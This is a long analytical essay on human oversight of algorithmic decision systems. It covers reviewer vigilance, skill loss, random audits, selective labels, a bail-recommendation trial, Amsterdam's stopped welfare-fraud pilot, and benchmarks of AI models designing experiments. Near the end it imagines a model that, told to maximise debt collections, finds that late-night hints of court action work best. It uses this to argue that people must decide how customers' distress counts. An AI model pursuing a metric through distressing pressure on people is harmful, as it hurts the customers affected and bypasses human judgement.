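Much of the evidence since then supports Green. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to override, and European recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. But the hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had the caller's account and the original records, caught scores that were too low. People's ability to oversee an algorithm seems to depend heavily on what else they know and can find out, and a law can influence both.

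*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the related argument that the law, when assigning responsibility, should distinguish between a person who only monitors a system, one who acts once at the end, and one who works with it throughout. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that oversight depends on relationships among the people around a system. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors is an example.

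The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crick cites Crootof and colleagues (2023), who list several others, such as justifying a decision and being accountable for it. A South African applicant needed to explain a bank deposit to someone. A trial that measured how often officials spotted faulty scores would not have captured the value of that conversation.

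This is a strong reason to keep a person whom applicants can reach, but a weak reason to let an agency claim without evidence that its staff catch errors. Green's rule would need to make agencies examine how well their staff decide without an algorithm, though. If agencies only have to prove that staff can oversee one, they may keep a process that makes more mistakes. Evidence from before the launch can also go out of date, because reviewers' behaviour can change. In the western American county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the effect of showing staff a score shrank over time.

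## Evidence on training, skill loss and the work of reviewers

Evidence collected before a launch also goes out of date because the software's sorting changes which cases people see. Suppose 100 of an organisation's 10,000 cases contain a serious problem. Before the sorting, a reviewer encounters a serious problem in about one case in 100. The software then puts 90 of the 100 problem cases into an upper tier of 2,000 cases and leaves ten among the other 8,000. A reviewer in the upper tier encounters a problem in about one case in 22 and has lost most of the easy work. A reviewer who checks 100 lower-tier cases a day encounters one about every eight working days.

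### Missing what rarely appears

People miss a larger share of the items they are searching for when those items are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the result of an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images of baggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, some much rarer than others. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at an American hospital.

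| Task | When targets were common | When targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage images | 7% missed (targets in 50% of images) | 30% missed (1%) |
| Mammograms | 12% missed (50%) | 30% missed (about 1%) |
| Items in the game | 8% missed (each item above 1%) | 73% missed (each item below 0.15%) |

Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic.

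The six radiologists knew that the second session was a test, so it differed from their daily work in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have tried harder, not less, when the patients appeared to be real, but it is probably easier to concentrate for three hours than for nine months. The result is best read as the combined effect of rare positive cases and routine work, both of which a reviewer in a low-risk tier also faces.

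When targets are rare, people might miss a larger share of them because they become worse at recognising them, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found mainly the second. Rarity moved people towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift may be an overestimate, since smaller studies found larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

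The mammogram results don't quite fit this explanation. If the radiologists had only required more evidence, the standard model of such decisions implies that as missed cancers rose from 12% to 30%, false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10%. They fell only to 20%. This is weak evidence because there were only 50 healthy cases, but it suggests that the radiologists also searched less thoroughly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

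Players of the game missed items that were individually rare, regardless of what else they were finding. In the upper tier, an agent on yellow accounts who sees unaffordable debts every day could likewise overlook the rare victim of identity theft.

Reading a file also differs from searching an image, and rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories one at a time, without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened their idea of what belonged in it. A caseworker who rarely sees a dangerous referral and never learns the outcome might therefore start flagging harmless ones. Searchers who learn the right answer after each case shift further towards answering "absent" than those who don't, probably because they keep learning that targets are rare. Case-by-case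 feedback may help people learn when to trust a machine, as Berger and colleagues suggest, but in a low-risk tier it could also increase misses.

The Spanish screening trial doesn't show how well people would check cases they know software has rated low-risk. Its radiologists read the low-scoring mammograms without seeing the scores, so they had no reason to expect fewer cancers among them. Radiologists who knew the scores were low might miss more cancers.

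### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Working with a machine might also weaken people's skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and it ran on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies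 they did without AI (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on the AI are less focused and motivated without it.

The study had no comparison centre without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The result held after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether busier doctors hurried.

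The examinations with AI raise further doubt that lost skill explains the fall. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% that the same doctors achieved before they had AI. That gap could be chance, but a change in patients or workload would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Lost skill would explain both only if doctors also searched less carefully with the AI's help. About two thirds of the fall in detection without AI came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fall among the 14 men could be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

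Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health service avoided this problem by randomising whole facilities. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Doctors at the facilities without AI could not have come to rely on it there, so lost skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

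Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then looked for skill loss directly in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

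| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse at the end than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Based on the confidence intervals, a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, though the trial did not count smaller polyps. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so there is little evidence about them.

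Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Even a temporary loss could still be a problem for a collections department whose scoring system fails for a day, because its agents would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

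*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors. In examinations without AI, the doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that people may improve over three years for many reasons. Sánchez reviewed the medical evidence in October 2026 and found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Skill loss among experienced staff is therefore a reasonable worry, but nobody has shown that it is common or permanent.

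### Newcomers who never see the easy cases

The colonoscopy studies are somewhat reassuring about learning alongside a machine, despite Bainbridge's worry that newcomers would never acquire their predecessors' skills. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and concluded that training with AI improved their later work.

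But AI in colonoscopy helps with every patient, so a trainee still sees hundreds of healthy bowels. Triage removes the ordinary cases, so a new agent who starts on yellow accounts lacks that experience of what is normal. These studies can't show how much that matters.

Colonoscopy training gives an idea of how much ordinary practice a skill can require. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Gianotti and colleagues in which trainees' detection improved after about 140 supervised colonoscopies. Trainees needed about 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach adequate detection rates. Judging debts may be quicker to learn. A remedy in Bainbridge's spirit might give newcomers five green or red accounts a week, but if learning took even 300 ordinary accounts, they would need more than a year. Starting them on several weeks of unsorted accounts would be faster, but it would use up some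 of the time the sorting was meant to save.

### Warnings and experience

Many employers train reviewers by telling them that the software makes mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether it helps to also let people experience those mistakes. Their 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, with software that diagnosed faults. All knew the software could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. This group later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but not all of it, so the training reduced but did not eliminate the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

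Training can also make people reject good advice, so more checking doesn't always lead to better decisions. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues, who gave people feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed. The participants became too ready to report cancer, reversing the usual tendency to miss cancers when they are rare.

Whether such a change does more good than harm depends on the tier. In the earlier example of a thousand accounts, the machine is wrong on 15 of the 500 green accounts and 105 of the 300 yellow ones. Suppose agents review both tiers, each account has only two possible treatments, and training makes agents catch an extra 20% of the machine's errors but also wrongly override an extra 2% of its correct decisions.

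| Tier | Extra errors corrected | Extra needless overrides | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 10 | 7 more |
| Yellow | 21 | 4 | 17 fewer |

The same course improves decisions on yellow accounts but worsens them on green accounts. An employer who tests staff only on cases where the machine is wrong would see an improvement in both tiers. The test therefore also has to include cases where the machine is right, in roughly the proportion staff will see at work.

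*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have also improved detection by falsely telling people they had missed targets. An employer could hardly keep that up, because staff who found out would stop believing any feedback.

### Planted test cases

Many countries require airports to use software that projects a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

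Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not, and screeners found the job more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't judge how large the benefit is or whether the airports differed in other ways.

In a laboratory study by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in one display in ten, and the students got no feedback. When the researchers added 50 displays with a T to the 250 ordinary ones, and told students afterwards where the T was in the added displays, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

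In a later experiment, people searched for either a T or an O, and one particular letter of the two appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Planted cases therefore mainly help people find the kinds of case the organisation plants. A department that plants bankrupt customers among its green accounts may get better at finding bankruptcies but no better at finding stolen identities.

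The number of planted cases needed is a bigger obstacle. In the first experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A screening clinic with three cancers per 1,000 women would have to plant about 108 cancer cases per 1,000 women just to reach 10%, and radiologists would have to read them all. Evans and colleagues planted enough cases to triple the rate of cancer, and radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers. The radiologists received no feedback on the ones they missed, so this wasn't a full test of the airport method. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

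False alarms are another drawback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their participants searched for Ts, which are much easier to recognise than tumours.

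Planted cases are more useful for measuring attention than for maintaining it, because measuring it takes far fewer of them. But a small number is enough only to assess a team, not its individual members. With 50 planted cancers, the hospital's estimated miss rate of 30% could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Each radiologist saw only about four of the 50, which is too few to distinguish carelessness from bad luck.

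### What people want from an oversight job

Whether people use their skill also depends on how the organisation sets up the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 students and researchers, all with grading experience, to oversee an AI that had graded exam answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

Most reviewers began by regrading everything themselves, and found this slow and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them revert to old habits. The reviewers later proposed concentrating on answers where they could add something, such as those with full marks or none, or those of students who had narrowly failed. They asked for a clear role, an explanation of how the AI decides, a meaningful task and contact with colleagues.

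One participant looked for marks that were too generous and felt bad about it, because every correction hurt a student. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience. Reviewers in a collections department might also be more willing to look for customers the algorithm has treated too harshly than for those it has treated too leniently. Managers who care about both errors may need to explicitly assign reviewers to look for cases of excessive leniency.

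Faas and colleagues turned these discussions into 12 design considerations, which they did not test. One is a screen with a button to change a grade but none to accept it, so that overseers don't feel obliged to redo every case. This would save time, but it would also mean that leaving a grade unchanged counts as agreeing with it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the overseer would change from a gate into a switch, and an organisation that needs a person to decide every case could no longer say that a person had done so. Some participants also wanted to talk to an AI with a human-like character, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias.

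Explanations take time to use as well as to provide. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' own and came without reasons. Only one department consistently used the results in its final judgements, and its radiologists put extra work into finding the reasons for them. This suggests that reviewers with a few minutes per case will either ignore an unexplained result or simply accept it, though it doesn't prove that the extra work improved diagnoses.

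Gaube and colleagues add that organisations have to set up oversight deliberately, by naming the overseers, training them, and giving them time and clear responsibilities. This recommendation is sensible, but much less evidence exists on how far each condition changes decisions.

### Paperwork, colleagues and blame

Researchers have partly measured how the burden of disagreeing with a recommendation affects decisions. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the legislature recommended it, although departing from the recommendation took only a couple of words, so being able to share the blame probably mattered more to them than saving effort. In Allegheny County, staff investigated the riskiest reports equally often with or without a default that they needed a supervisor's approval to override. Extra paperwork therefore doesn't always change decisions, at least where staff have good information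 of their own.

The extra work of disagreeing with the machine may matter more when staff also have targets. Visa officers in Croydon had about 17 minutes for each application rated red, and later needed a manager's approval to grant one. If getting that approval takes five minutes, an officer who grants ten loses 50 minutes, enough time for about three more decisions. Managers could remove the difference in work by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agree with the machine. The inspectors' reports can't show how much this would help, because the ratings, targets and review rules all pushed officers in the same direction.

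Adding a colleague is a popular remedy, but the results are mixed. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, two people working together did not find more rare targets, while Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect. The Colorado child-protection teams made better choices when they had a score, but the trial did not compare teams with individuals, so it can't show whether discussion helped. In Douglas County, teams used discussion mainly to find reasons why scores they disagreed with were wrong.

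People also need to know who will answer for a mistake. One group in the grading study felt responsible for any errors, and a participant said that someone has to answer for the grade and "we can't say it is the AI". Feeling responsible can make reviewers more careful, but the effect depends on which mistakes have consequences for them. The Polish job-centre clerks apparently risked more by changing a profile than by leaving a wrong one in place. A clerk in that position who wants to avoid blame will agree with the computer, however well trained.

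## Experiments and checks inside a running process

Even with careful reviewers, an organisation can't tell whether their decisions were right without some idea of what would have happened if they had decided differently. A company that sends every red account to a collection agency never finds out which customers would have paid after a call from its own staff.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this selective-labels problem. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on such records learns how often an outcome occurs among the cases that people chose to treat in a certain way, which may differ from the rate among all cases. Suppose agents used to call a red customer only if they had heard that the customer had a new job, and half of those customers paid. The job isn't in the data, so the model would predict that half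 of all similar customers would pay after a call, with or without a new job. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists the same problem in medical diagnosis, child protection, hiring, education and tax audits.

### A few red accounts, chosen at random

The remedy is to handle a small random share of the cases in each tier as if they belonged to another tier. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 accounts a month turn red and each customer owes £100. The agency pays the company an average of £10 per account. A call costs £12 in staff time, and afterwards the customer pays either in full or nothing. Calling is better than using the agency if more than 22% of customers pay, because 22% of £100 is £22, which leaves £10 after the cost of the call. The model predicts that only 10% would pay.

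Each month the company picks 100 red accounts at random and its own staff call them. If the model is right, each call loses £2 on average, whereas the agency would have brought in £10, so the test costs 100 × £12 = £1,200 a month. In the first month, 30 customers pay. The true share is plausibly between 21% and 39%, a range that includes the break-even point, so the company continues. After two months, 60 of 200 have paid, and the plausible range is 24–36%. The model was too pessimistic, and the test has made money.

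The company can learn more by splitting the 200 accounts by score, assuming that the agency recovers £10 from either half.

| Red accounts | Called | Paid | Gain per account from calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half nearest the threshold | 100 | 45 | £23 |
| Other half | 100 | 15 | −£7 |

Calling all 2,000 customers would bring in £16,000 more a month than the agency does. Moving the threshold so that only the nearer half stays in-house would bring in £23,000 more.

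The company can learn other things from random exceptions in the other tiers. If it leaves a few green customers without a call for two weeks, it learns how many pay anyway, and so how much its trained callers add. If it lets the machine choose the treatment for a few yellow accounts, it learns whether the agents' reviews improve on that choice.

Finding rare errors takes much larger samples. In the Spanish screening trial, the software cleared 19,917 examinations, and standard reading found cancer in 11 of them. A random 5% check would have covered about 1,000 examinations and more likely than not missed all 11. A service could check more of the cases just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common, but it should still check a few of the rest in case the score is badly wrong for some of them.

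### Random audits beside targeted ones

The IRS, the US tax authority, has used a similar arrangement for decades. Its operational audits aim to collect money and concentrate on returns with high risk scores. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the risk model, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). Random audits take examiners' time away from suspicious returns, so the IRS gives up some revenue now to target later audits better.

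Some returns can have a higher chance of being sampled than others, as long as the chances are known. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* reports that the programme's first round covered about 46,000 returns between 2001 and 2004 and included extra returns from people with high incomes. If the IRS audits one high-income return in 100 and one ordinary return in 1,000 (invented rates), it can count each audited high-income return as 100 returns and each audited ordinary return as 1,000, so that the total represents all taxpayers.

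Examiners can miss errors even in randomly selected cases. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the IRS raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion to account for errors that examiners missed. Nearly half the estimate depends on this statistical correction, yet the IRS had not analysed why so much goes undetected. A company that has tired agents recheck its green accounts would face the same problem of missed errors.

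These audits are also slow. Projections of unpaid tax for 2022 drew on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, according to Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The IRS is now piloting AI to pick the research sample more efficiently, although GAO's *Tax Gap* found that its controls on these models did not fully match key accountability practices. The sample is useful only if every return has a known chance of selection above zero. If the AI excluded returns it classified as honest, the IRS would no longer find out whether those classifications were correct.

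Random checks can also help outsiders judge a risk profile. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple set of rules to choose which students to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) found that the rules contributed to indirect discrimination. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, could use random samples from 2014 and 2017 for a report on the same checks. Without such samples, an auditor who sees more violations in one group can't tell whether that group broke the rules more often or officials checked it more often.

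### Where a lottery would be wrong

Few people would object if a company called some red customers itself instead of using an agency. But no screening service should randomly clear women whose mammograms look suspicious. Colorado law requires an investigation of certain child abuse allegations, so an experiment there could not skip those investigations at random. A German bank that let software decide a random tenth of its loan applications would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for those decisions.

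A lottery is easier to defend when it gives people more care than usual, such as an extra reading of a low-risk mammogram. But a random tax audit takes up an honest person's time and causes them worry, and a random benefit investigation could delay money that someone needs for rent. Organisations should therefore keep such samples no larger than they need to answer the question, and tell investigators to treat the people in them like anyone else, which also makes the results comparable. In *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, Rotterdam says that it investigated benefit recipients in the same way whether its risk model or another method had picked them.

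When treatment can't be randomised, independent double review, as in the Spanish trial, can reveal some errors. This works for cancer because a biopsy can settle who was right. It can't reveal whether a debtor would have paid after a call, because a second review only adds another opinion on the file.

Another substitute is to assign cases to reviewers at random and compare strict reviewers with lenient ones, as researchers did with the bail judges. The comparison misleads if the reviewers also differ in another way that affects outcomes, such as lenient caseworkers giving families more help. Comparing cases just above and just below a threshold avoids that problem, but the results apply only to cases near the threshold. Sometimes researchers can calculate only a range for how well an algorithm would do. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026)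 gives such a range for when a judge knows things that the records leave out. Its exact estimates require assuming that the missing outcomes don't depend on anything outside the records.

### A judge who sees the score half the time

An organisation can also randomise what information the decision maker sees, while leaving every decision to that person. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risks that the person will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime, and a formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, but the judge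 saw it for only a randomly selected half of them.

Randomisation makes the comparison possible even though nobody knows how people who were asked for bail would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective labels problem). An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later missed court | 150 | 130 |
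| Signature bond, came to court | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

The judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who misses court, and asking for bail from someone who would have come anyway. Only the first kind can be observed, and the recommendation cuts it by 20. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would come to court on a signature bond. With the recommendation, the judge gave signature bonds to 20 more of these people, so 20 fewer of them faced bail. The recommendation therefore prevented about 40 errors in total, though nobody knows how many remain.

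The machine never decided alone, but its performance can be narrowed to a range. In the 943 real cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the two agreed on a signature bond in 510 and on bail in 149, so these cases don't affect the comparison. In another 195, the judge gave a signature bond where the machine would have set bail, and the records show how those people behaved. In the other 89, the judge set bail where the machine would not have, so no one knows how those people would have behaved with a signature bond. Assuming that all 89 would have misbehaved gives the machine's worst possible result, and assuming that none would have gives its best. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range further by using the group in which the judge saw the recommendation.

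In 1,891 cases, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge had seen it and 69.9% when the judge had not. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the number of errors. The machine alone would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. For missed court dates, the judge alone was the better choice if an unnecessary bail demand counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The machine was not clearly better at any tested ratio from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge.

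These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases in a single county. They seem to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm. That study compared the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the algorithm used a stricter threshold and would have set bail in 36% of the 943 cases, while the judge set it in 25%. Some of the algorithm's poor result may therefore come from the threshold rather than from how it ranks people. A judge who sees the recommendation in every second case might also learn the algorithm's logic and apply it in the others, which would hide part of the recommendation's effect.

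Even so, the design is much better than comparing a court before and after a reform. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the same researchers describe four before-and-after studies of reforms that included this assessment. Two found more releases without bail and no change in missed court dates, one found that missed dates fell from 30% to 24%, and one found that they eventually rose. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider evidence in *Man and machine* and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

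### The pilot that Amsterdam stopped

In Amsterdam, a test changed the city's decision to deploy a model called Smart Check. The city wanted the model to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

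Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it had labels only for cases that people had chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the whole population. Suppose a feature is four times as common in applications worth investigating as in others. If half of all applications are worth investigating, an application with this feature has an 80% chance of being worth investigating. If only 7% are, the chance is 23%. A model trained only on the first mixture will flag far too many people in the second.

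The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. It then reweighted the training cases, which removed most of the model's bias by nationality. Internal tests suggested that the model was now 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

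In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the new version. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the pilot in November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

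The live test was worth running because the earlier tests had predicted the opposite result. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Assigning applications at random to the model or to a caseworker would have given a fair comparison. The pilot was also small for measuring bias. If the model wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men out of equal numbers of each, for example, chance could easily explain the 22% difference.

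Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags, but not the new bias. The city instead stopped and returned to its caseworkers. That was defensible, but it did not make the process fair, because the city has not corrected the caseworkers' own bias, which it had measured.

### What to keep counting

A successful pilot can become outdated too, so an organisation has to keep measuring after the launch.

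| Measure | How to obtain it | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of overrides | Compare them with random exceptions that had similar scores | Overrides do no better than the random exceptions |
| Outcomes of accepted advice | Have a second person judge a random sample without seeing the advice | The second person finds errors the first accepted |
| Errors in the low-risk tier | Fully review a random sample of automated cases | Errors exceed a limit set before the launch |
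| Time per review | Log it by tier and time of day | Reviews become too short for reading the file |
| Case mix | Track the share of cases in each tier | The shares change although nobody moved a threshold |

The random exceptions are especially useful for judging overrides. Suppose agents keep 100 red accounts from going to the agency each month, and 40 of those customers pay after a call. If only 30% of the random red accounts with similar scores paid, the agents are evidently choosing better than chance, unless they try harder with customers they picked themselves.

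Managers also need to read the measures together. If the share of yellow accounts grows from 30% to 45% and the number of agents stays the same, the time per review has to fall by a third. A manager who looks only at the time might think the agents have become faster.

### Who may move the threshold

A change that sends more cases to people is usually safe to make quickly if enough people are available to handle them. The head of the collections team should therefore be able to lower the score at which automation stops, and any agent should be able to hold a single case and report a suspected fault. Changes that remove people from cases should be made more slowly, because the resulting errors may stay hidden. They should require approval from someone who gains nothing from faster processing and has seen results from a random sample. The organisation should also record every threshold change,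 or nobody will be able to interpret the figures for the surrounding months.

The power to stop the system should not belong only to the people who built it. In Amsterdam, members of the project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it and had to explain the decision to the elected council. The team may have been right that it could fix the faults. But people who have spent years on a system are poorly placed to decide how long the public should put up with its errors, so it helps to write down before the launch which results would end the trial.

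### Who chooses the experiments

Mankins and Sherer wrote in Harvard Business Review that people would still have to work out which experiments to run and to interpret the results. People no longer have a clear advantage in skill, at least in designing experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test described each experiment and a separate coding agent ran it, so that coding ability would not decide the result. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem was the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that benchmark (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

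The experts were still better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. In a collections department, a model that does this might adopt a customer message that had done better only by chance. Requiring a minimum sample would prevent most of these mistakes.

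The bigger limitation is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and the measures of success themselves. When they hid the measure on four problems, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Other tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. When choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that models' proposals matched later human research in broad direction but not in concrete approach.

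Basing a permanent human role on these gaps would be risky. The last two tests count agreement with human researchers as success, so a model with better but unusual ideas would do badly on them. Models are also improving fast. On Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Responsibility to the people affected is a more durable reason. Suppose a company tells a model to maximise the money it collects, minus costs. The model tests hundreds of messages and finds that hints of court action, sent late at night, work best. Even if the experiment is flawless, nobody has decided whether customers' distress should count. The company could add distress to the measure, but no experiment can determine how many pounds that distress is worth. A capable model might well point out this problem, perhaps sooner than a manager would, but it couldn't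 lose its job over the answer, and the customers' elected representatives couldn't question it.

The people affected may also object to the experiment itself. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, wrote in 2022 that the Smart Check experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Someone with authority had to accept this objection or explain why not, because a better sample or a more accurate model would not have answered it. The city went ahead with the experiment.

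Managers who are responsible for experiments still need some skill, because they can't sensibly refuse a proposal they don't understand. They also can't properly consider 300 proposals a week, just as users of coding agents don't consider every approval prompt. Managers could instead decide in advance which treatments are off limits, how many customers a test may include and what result would end it. The model could then choose among permitted messages and calling times on its own, leaving managers time to consider the few proposals that go further, such as testing harsher terms for customers who can't pay.
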